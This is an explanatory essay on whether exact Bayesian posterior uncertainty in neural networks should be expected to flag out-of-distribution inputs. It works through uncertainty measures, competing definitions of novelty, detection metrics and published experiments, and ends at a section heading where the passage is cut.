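# Whether Bayesian Posterior Uncertainty Should Be Expected to Flag Out-of-Distribution Inputs

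## Bayesian neural networks, their uncertainty, and the expectation placed on it

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single trained setting. Ordinary training searches for one set of weights that fits the data well, even though many other sets would fit about as well. A Bayesian network gives each set a probability and predicts by averaging over them. When the predictions from plausible sets differ for an input, the averaged prediction is less certain, and the amount of difference measures how much the prediction depends on what the data did not determine.

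Many researchers also expect this disagreement to indicate when an input is unlike anything in the training data. A network trained on photographs of animals would then give an uncertain prediction for a chest X-ray, and a person could step in. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) describe this as a widely held assumption and dispute it in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*.

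### From prior to prediction

In supervised learning, the training set D consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each input x comes from a distribution p(x), for instance the distribution of photographs that people upload to a website. Each label y comes from a conditional distribution p(y | x), the probability of each label given that photograph. The aim is to learn p(y | x) well enough to predict labels for new inputs. A network with weights w computes a function f(x; w), whose output determines a predicted distribution over labels, p(y | f(x; w)). In classification, the last step is usually a softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs (its logits) into positive numbers that sum to one.

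Bayesian inference begins with a prior p(w), a distribution over weights that the modeller picks before seeing any data. A Gaussian centred on zero is the usual choice. Conditioning on the data multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting of the weights gives to the observed labels:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ; w))

The result is the posterior. Weights that account well for the labels gain probability at the expense of weights that do not. To predict the label of a new input x, the network averages over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability, which gives the posterior predictive:

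p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | f(x; w)) p(w | D) dw

A network's weights affect its predictions only through the function they produce, so it is often more useful to think about functions directly. An architecture and a prior on its weights imply a distribution over functions, called the function-space prior. Conditioning on data turns this prior into a posterior over functions.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a finite network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the trained weights, with a covariance determined by the curvature there. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples and comes closest to the exact posterior, but it takes a lot of computation. Many people also use deep ensembles, which are several networks trained from different random starting points,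 in place of posterior samples. When a Bayesian network is confident about a strange input, the cause may be the posterior itself or the approximation to it, and a single experiment with one approximate method cannot determine which.

### Measuring the uncertainty

The simplest measure is the maximum softmax probability, the largest entry in the predicted distribution over labels. A low value means an uncertain prediction. It needs no posterior, since a single network also has a largest softmax output. Predictive entropy uses the whole predicted distribution. For probabilities p₁, …, p_C over C classes, the entropy is

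H(p) = − Σ p_c log₂ p_c

which is zero bits when one class has all the probability and log₂ C bits when the classes share it equally.

Both of these use only the averaged prediction, which doesn't show why the probability is spread across labels. An even split between two labels can arise because the input leaves the label ambiguous, as in D'Angelo and Henning's example of an image too blurry to identify the object in it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the true relation between input and label were known. An even split can also arise because half of the plausible models assign high probability to one label and half to the other. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right and can be reduced with more data.

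An identity from information theory separates the two:

H(p(y | x, D)) = average over the posterior of H(p(y | f(x; w))) + I(y; w | x, D)

The left side of the equation is the predictive entropy. The average entropy of the individual models is the posterior's estimate of the aleatoric part. The remaining term, I, is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It measures how much we would learn, on average, about which weights are right by observing the label at x. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all models with posterior probability give the same prediction at x.

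Suppose the posterior assigns probability 1/2 to each of two models, and one outputs (0.9, 0.1) while the other outputs (0.1, 0.9). Their average output is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own output has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If both models output (0.5, 0.5) instead, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each model's own output, and the mutual information is 0 bits.

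| | Models in conflict | Models both undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) |
| Averaged prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the models | 0.469 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Variance of the output for class 1 | 0.16 | 0 |

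The last row is an instance of function variance, the variance of the model's output at one input across the posterior. Function variance is the natural measure in regression, where the output is a number. If the labels have constant Gaussian noise, the variance of the predicted label is the noise variance plus the function variance, so regression has a version of the same split.

The choice between these measures matters a good deal for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) points out that detectors based on entropy or on a low maximum probability risk flagging inputs that are merely ambiguous, for example when a dataset has thousands of classes. D'Angelo and Henning rely on disagreement between models for the same reason. Some experimental evidence also supports preferring mutual information. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper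 Scoring Rules* (2025) compares three measures of epistemic uncertainty on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using models from ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. Mutual information separated the unfamiliar datasets best. So if the expectation about Bayesian networks is right for any measure, it should be right for mutual information and function variance.

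If both models output (0.9, 0.1) on a picture that belongs to neither class, the entropy is only 0.469 bits and the mutual information is zero, so no measure in the table flags the picture. The dispute is about whether a posterior can end up in this state on a novel input, and how often.

These numbers compare models within the chosen class, so they don't measure uncertainty about whether that class contains the true p(y | x). If no setting of the weights matches it, the posterior may still concentrate on the least bad setting, and the models will agree on something false. D'Angelo and Henning acknowledge this gap but assume that the model class contains the truth. This assumption favours the Bayesian network, so problems that remain under it cannot be attributed to a badly chosen model class.

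### What counts as out-of-distribution

Novelty is harder to define than uncertainty. Literally, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from a distribution other than the one that produced the training inputs. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formalises the idea as a difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in training and at test time. This definition compares two distributions, but a detector receives a single input. For example, training inputs might follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and test inputs a much narrower normal distribution with the same mean. The distributions differ, but every typical test input lies where training inputs are most common, so inspecting one such input could not show which distribution it came from.

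D'Angelo and Henning therefore define OOD by properties of the input itself. They count a point as OOD if it is unlikely under p(x), or if it lies outside the support of p(x), the region where training inputs can occur. They don't present this as the correct definition, and say that no universal mathematical one exists, but they argue that a guarantee about OOD inputs requires some definition.

Research on image classifiers mostly uses a different vocabulary. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) divides changes in the data into semantic shift and covariate shift. Under semantic shift, the test inputs belong to classes absent from training. Under covariate shift, the classes and p(y | x) stay the same but p(x) changes, for instance because the lighting or picture style is different. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) models an image as the product of semantic content, which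 alone determines the label, and covariate content such as style and lighting. Whether a feature counts as semantic or covariate depends on the labelling scheme. Snow is background in many datasets, but it is a label in ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs. Usage of the terms also varies. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "semantic shift" for a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, which need not involve a new class.

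Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs. Nearly all its training photographs were taken in daytime, with perhaps one in a hundred thousand from an infrared camera at night. Whether an infrared picture of a cat is OOD for this classifier depends on the definition. It is OOD if the term means having low density under p(x), but not if it means lying outside the support, because such pictures did occasionally appear in training. A researcher who means semantic shift will call it in-distribution, because it shows no new class. If the classifier now runs on a night camera, where every picture looks like this, a researcher who includes covariate shift will call it OOD. A daytime photograph of a fox is the opposite case, with a new class but a familiar appearance.

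Published papers also disagree about whether covariate-shifted inputs count as OOD. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) places them within the OOD region. *COOkeD* (2025) treats them as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to classify them. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that most work in the field used "OOD" to mean semantic shift, though some researchers also wanted to detect covariate shift because it tends to hurt accuracy.

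These definitions call for opposite behaviour. A network that labels the infrared cat "cat" with full confidence is generalising well by the standard of *COOkeD* but failing to flag an unusual input by the standard of low density, so no posterior can satisfy both. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made progress on only one kind. A claim that Bayesian networks "detect OOD inputs" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which inputs count as OOD.

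### Scoring a detector

In practice, researchers usually use datasets in place of a definition of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes the popular approach, in which researchers train a supervised model on in-distribution data and then examine its uncertainty, logits or internal features. They compute an OOD score for each input, such as the mutual information, and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The test set mixes held-out inputs from the training distribution with inputs from another dataset.

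Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged by mistake at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

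FPR@95 concentrates on a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and gives the share of OOD inputs that this threshold also accepts. Lower is better. ("False positive" here means an OOD input that passes as familiar.)

A score can have a good AUROC and a very poor FPR@95. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits uses predictive entropy as its score. 90% of the test digits are clean and score below every OOD image. The other 10% are scrawls that could be a 4 or a 9, and they score above every OOD image. A random OOD image outscores a random digit 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. But a threshold that accepts 95% of digits has to accept half of the scrawls, which puts it above every OOD image, so the FPR@95 is 100%. Using mutual information as the score could fix this. If all plausible models agree that a scrawl is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, its mutual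 information is near zero, like that of a clean digit. The fix works only if those same models disagree about the OOD images.

Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so dividing every mutual information in the test by a thousand would change neither metric. A model can therefore have a good AUROC even if its posterior is nearly certain about everything, including the OOD images.

### Where the expectation came from

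The idea that Bayesian neural networks are less confident on unfamiliar inputs is about as old as the networks themselves. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, described a way to train networks that also gives error bars on their outputs. In a companion paper, *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992), he argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior rather than computed from the most probable weights alone. He called the effect "moderation" and reported that it improved performance.

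Moderation weakens a prediction when the models in the posterior disagree. With two classes, a logit of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95. If the posterior is split evenly between logits of 2.5 and 3.5, the averaged probability is still 0.95. If it is split evenly between −1 and 7, the mean logit is again 3, but the average of the two probabilities (0.27 and 0.999) is only 0.63. Moderation will therefore temper predictions far from the data only if the models' logits spread out there.

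MacKay's classification paper also derived a criterion for selecting data by how much information they would provide. This is close to what mutual information measures directly, which is how much we would learn about the model from a label. Using mutual information to decide whether an input is out-of-distribution needs its own justification.

A few years later the expectation was explicit. Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, listed among the benefits of the approach that it can avoid the overconfident predictions which conventional classifiers make in regions of sparse data. For regression he used MacKay's Gaussian approximation, which gives the predicted label a variance of

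σ²(x) = 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g

Here 1/β is the noise variance. The vector g holds the derivatives of the network's output at x with respect to each weight, and the matrix A holds the curvature of the training error around the trained weights. Bishop applied the formula to 30 points generated from a sine curve, with a network of four hidden units, and remarked that the error bars were larger where there was little data, "as we might expect". The example illustrates the expectation well, but it is only one curve with a one-dimensional input. The formula contains no term for the distance between x and the data. The error bar widens where the output is sensitive to combinations of weights that the data constrain only weakly, and whether that happens at unfamiliar inputs depends on the network.

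The expectation reached modern deep learning largely through Gal and Ghahramani's *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015). Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani argued that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a layered model built from distributions over functions. To estimate the predictive variance, a user leaves dropout on at prediction time, passes the same input through the network many times, and adds a noise term to the sample variance of the outputs. Since this required no change to networks already trained with dropout, it made Bayesian uncertainty seem to take almost no extra work.

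Their motivating example was a sketch of an idealised two-class problem. At a point far outside the training range, a single fitted function assigns probability 1 to a class, while averaging over a distribution of functions gives a more cautious answer. Their first experiment illustrated the same point with about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the early part of the record, then used them to predict values well beyond it. The standard dropout network confidently predicted a value that made no sense. The version with repeated random passes was also wrong, but its uncertainty was large, as was that of a Gaussian process fitted for comparison.

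In that experiment, the plotted band covers two standard deviations for the networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. For the network with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, Gal and Ghahramani drew eight standard deviations to make the band visible. The standard deviation that dropout produced therefore depended heavily on the choice of unit, which complicates the interpretation of the result.

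After that, unfamiliar datasets became a routine test for new inference methods. D'Angelo and Henning list seven papers from 2017 to 2021 that introduced such methods and evaluated them on OOD benchmarks, including earlier work by each of them. They argue that this practice creates a false impression that the true posterior is a good OOD detector, because if better inference is expected to produce better detection, perfect inference should produce the best.

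Despite the criticism, recent papers still use OOD data to evaluate uncertainty. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, compares a new non-Bayesian method with a Bayesian network and others by training on CIFAR-10 and testing on street-view house numbers and on photographs of landscapes and buildings. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, a model with a good uncertainty measure is expected to have higher epistemic uncertainty on data it has not encountered before. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) gives a reason: because the model has not seen the OOD domain in training, it "should register higher epistemic uncertainty" there. The whole argument depends on this inference, but the paper does not derive it. It does caution that AUROC reflects both the quality of the uncertainty measure and the kind of shift being tested.

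### The question

Let p(w | D) be the exact posterior of a network given labelled data D, and let x be an input that is novel in some stated sense. Does conditioning on D give a reason to expect higher mutual information or function variance at x than on fresh inputs from p(x)? If so, which assumptions about the prior, the architecture and the sense of novelty does that reason depend on?

The word "exact" excludes failures caused by approximate inference, and the restriction to epistemic measures excludes ambiguous inputs. D'Angelo and Henning pose nearly the same question but require the uncertainty to be provably high. They also point out that a positive answer requires the models that remain plausible after training to agree with one another on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD inputs. Gaussian process regression with certain kernels meets this condition. For neural networks,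 the agreement is easier to explain than the disagreement, because a model that contradicts the training labels loses posterior probability. The likelihood has no factor for any input outside the training set, so disagreement at a novel input must come from differences among the functions that the prior allows and the data do not rule out.

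## The argument that predictive uncertainty and input novelty are different quantities

*probly* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, calls an input from a distribution absent from training "the prototypical case of ignorance". The argument against expecting posterior uncertainty to flag such inputs is that whether an input is new and whether its label is in doubt are separate questions. Most people have never added 48,213 and 71,906, but anyone who knows how to add can find the sum with confidence. The same people have seen many coin tosses and still can't predict the next one.

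For Bayesian neural networks, the argument goes as follows:

1. The network models p(y | x) and has no model of p(x).
2. Its uncertainty at x is therefore uncertainty about the label of x.
3. Nothing in Bayes' rule makes the plausible models disagree more about labels where inputs are rarer under p(x).

It follows, as D'Angelo and Henning write, that Bayesian statistics and OOD detection "have no intrinsic connection".

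The claims about what the network is modelling are close to definitions. A classifier of handwritten digits divides a total probability of one among the ten digits for every input, including a photograph of a shirt, and cannot assign any to "not a digit". Training doesn't change this, because the likelihood has no factor for the shirt. The claim about Bayes' rule needs more defence, because the training inputs do appear in the posterior.

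### How the training inputs enter the posterior

Suppose the modeller also describes the inputs, using a separate set of parameters φ. The joint model of an input and its label is

p(x, y | φ, w) = p(x | φ) p(y | x, w)

If the priors on φ and w are independent, conditioning on the training set gives

p(φ, w | D) ∝ [ p(φ) ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | φ) ] × [ p(w) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) ]

The left bracket contains everything the model learns about which inputs are common. The weights w appear only in the right bracket, so φ and w remain independent after training. *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling* (2007) derives this result and concludes that, under such a prior, unlabelled inputs are irrelevant to predicting new labels. *Generative vs. Discriminative modeling under the lens of uncertainty quantification* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for models of the label given the input, and *On the Role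 of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) does so for the case where the input causes the label.

Suppose the owner of the earlier classifier, trained to tell cats from dogs on daytime photographs, adds a million infrared pictures to the training set without labels. Infrared pictures go from very rare to very common, so a model of p(x) would change a great deal. The posterior over w does not change, so the mutual information at every infrared picture stays the same. Mutual information therefore cannot be a measure of how rare an input is.

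Labelled inputs do affect the uncertainty, because they determine where the model had to match a label. A one-parameter regression shows how. Let y = wx plus noise of variance 1, with a standard normal prior on w. The function variance at a new input x is

x² / (1 + Σᵢ xᵢ²)

Take 100 labelled inputs from a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 1, so that the sum is about 10,100.

| New input | Distance from the training mean | Standard deviation of the function |
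|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| −10 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

The training inputs affect this uncertainty only through the sum of their squares, which determines how tightly the labels constrain the slope. The input 0 is ten standard deviations from the training mean, yet its function variance is zero because every line in the class passes through the origin. The input −10 is further away and has the same uncertainty as the centre of the training data. Of these three inputs, only 20 has higher uncertainty than the centre, as is usually expected of inputs far from the training data. All of this uncertainty is epistemic, so separating out the aleatoric part would not make it rise consistently with distance from the training data.

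The separation between φ and w depends on their priors being independent. *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling* points out that unlabelled inputs become relevant if the prior or the model's structure links the two sets of parameters. In a mixture model, for example, each class can produce its own cluster of inputs, so learning where the clusters lie also provides information about labels. A standard Bayesian neural network has no such link. Adding one would let p(x) influence which functions are plausible, but the modeller's choice of link would determine whether those functions disagreed at rare inputs.

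### Two hypotheses that differ everywhere

D'Angelo and Henning give a simple case in which an input's novelty has no effect on epistemic uncertainty. The model class contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g and cover a bounded region. Once the labels have ruled out h, no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input, inside or outside that region.

For example, let g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1, with equal prior probabilities and noise of variance 1. If g generates the labels, each label adds 1/2 on average to the log-odds in favour of g. After 20 labels the expected log-odds are 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. At those odds the function variance is about 0.000045 at both x = 0.5 and x = 1,000,000. The inference is exact and the class contains the true function, so the result is not due to a poor approximation or a badly chosen model.

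Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs the opposite case. The only possible inputs are 0 and 1, and every training input is 0. A hidden fair coin flip J determines the label at input 1, while the labels at input 0 are random coin flips whatever J is. The hypotheses J = 0 and J = 1 therefore make the same predictions at input 0 but opposite predictions at input 1, so no number of training labels can favour either one. The mutual information stays at 1 bit at input 1 and is zero at input 0. In this example, mutual information separates the novel input from the familiar one perfectly.

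Bayes' rule works the same way in both constructions. The outcomes differ because a label in the training region determines which of g and h holds outside it, but gives no information about which of the two values of J holds there.

Young's example also shows that the usual expectation is partly right. Rare inputs tend to have few labels, and uncertainty about them will be high if no other labels bear on theirs. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier trains on 10,000 pictures and one picture in 100,000 is infrared. About nine times in ten, the training set will contain no infrared pictures. If the prior treats infrared animals as a separate problem, posterior uncertainty about them stays high. If the prior instead favours functions that recognise a cat by its outline under any lighting, the daytime labels settle the infrared ones too, even though infrared pictures are just as rare.

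Disagreement between samples from the exact posterior is also different from disagreement between trained networks. In a noisier version of Young's construction, the label at input 1 matches J with probability 0.9, which makes the true mutual information 0.531 bits. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem, and their estimated mutual information fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. Each network had learned the best single prediction, a probability of 0.5, so the networks agreed. Samples from the true posterior would have been split between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

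### Mismatches in trained classifiers

These constructions show that such mismatches are possible, and Li and colleagues provide evidence in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that similar ones occur in ordinary image classifiers. They look for familiar inputs with uncertain labels and novel inputs with confident labels.

Li and colleagues took their familiar but uncertain inputs from ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the photographs show objects from more than one class, such as a desk and a keyboard. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these multi-label images, then measured label uncertainty in four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and in a much larger one pretrained on data from across the internet. The multi-label images had clearly higher uncertainty on average than the other ImageNet images. When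 label uncertainty was used to distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The detector had lost most of its advantage over chance, even though every multi-label image came from the training distribution.

For the opposite mismatch, they used the "Striped" category of Textures, a collection of surface-pattern photographs. Scores based on the networks' outputs performed about as well as chance on these pictures. In a smaller experiment that makes the cause easier to see, Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image network, to distinguish automobiles from trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of them "truck" with high confidence, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. The network had learned features that separate trucks from automobiles, and the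 dogs had enough of the truck features to receive that label.

They also measured FPR@95 for 14 networks, using ImageNet-1K as the familiar data and ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as the novel data. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, the networks accepted an average of 66.5% of the novel images as familiar. The other output-based scores also averaged above 60%. Rates varied by network and dataset, and larger networks did better. With predictive entropy as the score, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, accepted 82% of ImageNet-OOD and 52% of Textures. ViT-G/14, a far larger network, accepted 45% and 33%.

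Their language experiment is harder to interpret. They trained a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on SNLI, a dataset of sentences taken from image captions. At least 95% of the SNLI examples were classified as familiar. But SNLI has the same task and labels as the training data, so the network's confident answers may be correct. As with the infrared cat, whether this is a failure depends on which inputs count as OOD.

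### Looking at features instead of labels

Looking for novelty in a network's internal features instead of its label distribution can also fail. Li and colleagues tested this approach using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary. They trained a network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tried to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' because the task didn't require the network to tell the two animals apart.

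This matters for Bayesian methods that keep the features fixed and put a posterior only on the last layer. If a dog and a cat have the same features, every setting of the last layer gives them the same prediction, so the dog gets the same uncertainty as the cat, however accurate the posterior is.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lay in the features themselves by training a linear classifier to separate familiar from novel images, using examples of both. The classifier couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, and for ViT-G/14, one minus the AUROC was above 0.05. They treat this remaining error as a limit on any method that uses the features, although a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

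Choosing which features to measure was also difficult. Keeping only the directions that best revealed a particular set of novel images raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A designer who doesn't know what the novel images will be can't know which directions to keep.

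Nearly all of these results measure the label uncertainty or the features of a single trained network, so they bear on epistemic uncertainty only indirectly. The network that labelled dogs "truck" might belong to a posterior in which other plausible networks label them "automobile". Mutual information would then be high even though each network was confident. The experiment shows only that one function fitting the labels can be confident about a dog, not how many of the others would give it the same label. Li and colleagues' most direct test of epistemic uncertainty examines how detection changes as the training set grows.

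Tests that do use several models give more support to the usual expectation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* reports AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.87 for mutual information across ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and three unfamiliar datasets. So uncertainty and novelty are clearly associated on these benchmarks. This is compatible with the argument, which is only that the association is not guaranteed. Anyone who relies on it therefore needs a reason to think it will hold for other networks and other kinds of novelty.

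### Does a rich class of functions guarantee disagreement?

D'Angelo and Henning raise the objection to their own example that a class of two functions is very unlike a neural network. Neural networks can approximate a huge variety of functions, so for almost any input outside the training set, some of these functions match every training label but give very different answers at that input. Perhaps that variety is enough to produce disagreement on novel inputs.

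Mutual information, however, depends on how much posterior probability is on the functions that disagree, not merely on whether such functions exist. Suppose every function gives a definite answer to a yes-or-no question at some novel input. If half of the posterior probability is on functions that answer "yes" and half on functions that answer "no", the mutual information is 1 bit. If 99.9% is on functions that answer "yes", it is 0.011 bits. In both cases, the class may contain infinitely many functions that answer "no".

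Counting weights also overstates the variety of functions they can represent. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that many different settings of the weights can represent the same function. For example, the units in a ten-unit hidden layer can be reordered in more than 3.6 million ways without changing any output. A posterior can therefore spread over an enormous region of weight space while its predictions hardly vary.

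A further difficulty appears when the class is as rich as possible, as with a prior that treats the label of every distinct input as a separate fair coin flip. Its functions disagree as much as possible away from the training points, so the mutual information is 1 bit both for a photograph of a shirt and for a new handwritten 7 that is not an exact copy of a training image. The AUROC for separating such photographs from new digits is therefore 0.5, and the model has learned nothing that it can apply to new digits.

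Useful detection requires a prior between these extremes. The training labels must determine the label of the new 7 but not that of the shirt, so the prior has to encode a suitable notion of which inputs are similar. Variety among functions is necessary, since the two-hypothesis class fails without it, but which inputs count as similar still depends on the architecture and the prior.

### Distributional uncertainty

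Another response accepts that novelty differs from doubt about a label and gives it a separate place in the model. Malinin and Gales proposed this in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), using the term "distributional uncertainty" for uncertainty that arises from a mismatch between training and test distributions. For each input, their network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities μ, instead of a single set of class probabilities. The prediction becomes

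p(y | x, D) = ∫∫ p(y | μ) p(μ | x, w) p(w | D) dμ dw

Here p(y | μ) represents the ambiguity of the label, p(w | D) represents uncertainty about the weights, and the middle factor, p(μ | x, w), represents distributional uncertainty. This last distribution should be narrow and concentrated on one label for a clear photograph of a known class, narrow around an even split for an ambiguous photograph, and wide for a novel photograph.

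The proposal identifies a real difference between these inputs, but a network cannot learn it from ordinary labelled data. When each training input has one label, the likelihood depends only on the average of μ. With two classes, a distribution spread evenly over all values of μ and one tightly concentrated around (0.5, 0.5) both give each label a probability of 1/2, so these labels cannot determine how wide the distribution should be. Malinin and Gales supplied that information by also training their networks on out-of-distribution examples, with a flat distribution as the target.

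Some evidence also suggests that such an output may not detect novelty without careful design. *probly* tested evidential models, a related family of networks whose outputs express uncertainty about class probabilities. They were among the worst performers on OOD detection with ImageNet as the in-distribution data.

D'Angelo and Henning raise a similar conceptual problem, starting from the posterior. The data never include labels outside the support of p(x), so the function variance there may remain above zero even with unlimited data. They doubt that "epistemic" is the right word for uncertainty that the problem's own data cannot reduce, but keep it for lack of a better one. If a digit classifier is given an image of a shirt, it is unclear what the uncertainty is even about, because the true p(y | x) exists only where the data-generating process can produce x, and so the shirt has no correct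 digit.

Young also argues for a third category, but defines it by what would remove the uncertainty. More data from the same source reduces some epistemic uncertainty, but uncertainty in the third category falls only with data from elsewhere, such as a single label at input 1 in the example above. This category is not the same as novelty either, because if both values of J gave the same label at input 1, the uncertainty there would be zero even though the input would still be absent from the training data.

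### Modelling the inputs directly

If p(x) is what is missing, the natural remedy is to model it and flag inputs with low density. A density model at least describes the inputs, but low density may not be a good measure of novelty. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two normal distributions.

Let familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and novel inputs follow N(2, 1). A perfect model of the familiar inputs ranks a new input by its distance from 0. This gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred at a large negative number ranks inputs simply by how large they are, which raises the AUROC to 0.921, even though it describes the familiar data terribly. The reason is that the best score is the ratio

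p(x | OOD) / p(x) = exp(2x − 2)

which increases with x. Knowing p(x) provides only the denominator.

Density is still a reasonable compromise when the novel inputs might lie on either side of the familiar ones. If they come from N(−2, 1) instead, ranking by size gives an AUROC of 0.079, while the perfect density model still gives 0.855. But density can also fail badly even when the model has no error. In the earlier case, where the novel inputs have the same mean as the familiar ones but a much narrower spread, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the perfect density model an AUROC of 0.063, so it ranks a novel input as the more familiar one about 94% of the time.

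Nalisnick and colleagues reported a comparable result for images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Later work, which Li and colleagues cite, traced such failures in one family of density models to a reliance on correlations between nearby pixels, which provide little information about whether a picture shows an animal or a number.

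Density also depends on the coordinates used to record the data. Under N(0, 1), the density at 0 is about 90 times the density at 3. Replacing each value with its percentile in the training distribution loses no information, but it gives every value the same density, including 0 and 3. Le Lan and Dinh made this argument in general form in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020). The ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x) stays the same, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

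Li and colleagues found the same tension in larger models between fitting familiar data and detecting novel data. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to ResNet-50's features for ImageNet, then gradually replaced its fitted covariance with a much cruder one. Detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as the fit worsened. Among density models of different sizes trained on photographs of faces, those that fitted the faces best were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10. The Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed on Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy texture photographs accurately despite never having trained on them.

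One proposed repair is to ask whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. In 10,000 dimensions, almost all samples from a standard normal distribution lie at a distance of about 100 from the origin, so the origin is highly atypical even though it has the highest density. However, whether a point counts as typical depends on what is measured. The average of the coordinates is close to 0 for nearly every sample, so the origin is typical by that measure. The point whose coordinates are all 1 is typical by distance, which is exactly 100, but its average is 100 standard deviations from 0. D'Angelo and Henning add that typicality, in its standard form, applies to sets of inputs and not to single ones.

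Choosing what to measure again requires defining novelty. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the breeds accurately will therefore rate an ordinary dog as far more unusual than an ordinary cat, which doesn't help detect horses. A coarser model that distinguishes only dogs from cats avoids this problem, but its designer has to know in advance that breed doesn't matter.

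## What happens to the uncertainty as training data grow

A horse is as foreign to a cat-and-dog classifier after ten million training photographs as after a thousand. Epistemic uncertainty, however, is supposed to shrink as labels accumulate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues base an argument on this difference:

1. With unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior contracts to a single setting of the weights.
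2. No plausible models are then left to disagree, so epistemic uncertainty is zero at every input.
3. OOD inputs still exist.
4. Epistemic uncertainty and being OOD are therefore different quantities.

They also draw the practical conclusion that Bayesian methods and ensembles get worse at separating familiar from novel inputs as in-distribution data grow. The argument doesn't fully support this, because the uncertainty scores can all shrink towards zero without changing order, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

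### The experiment with a Bayesian last layer

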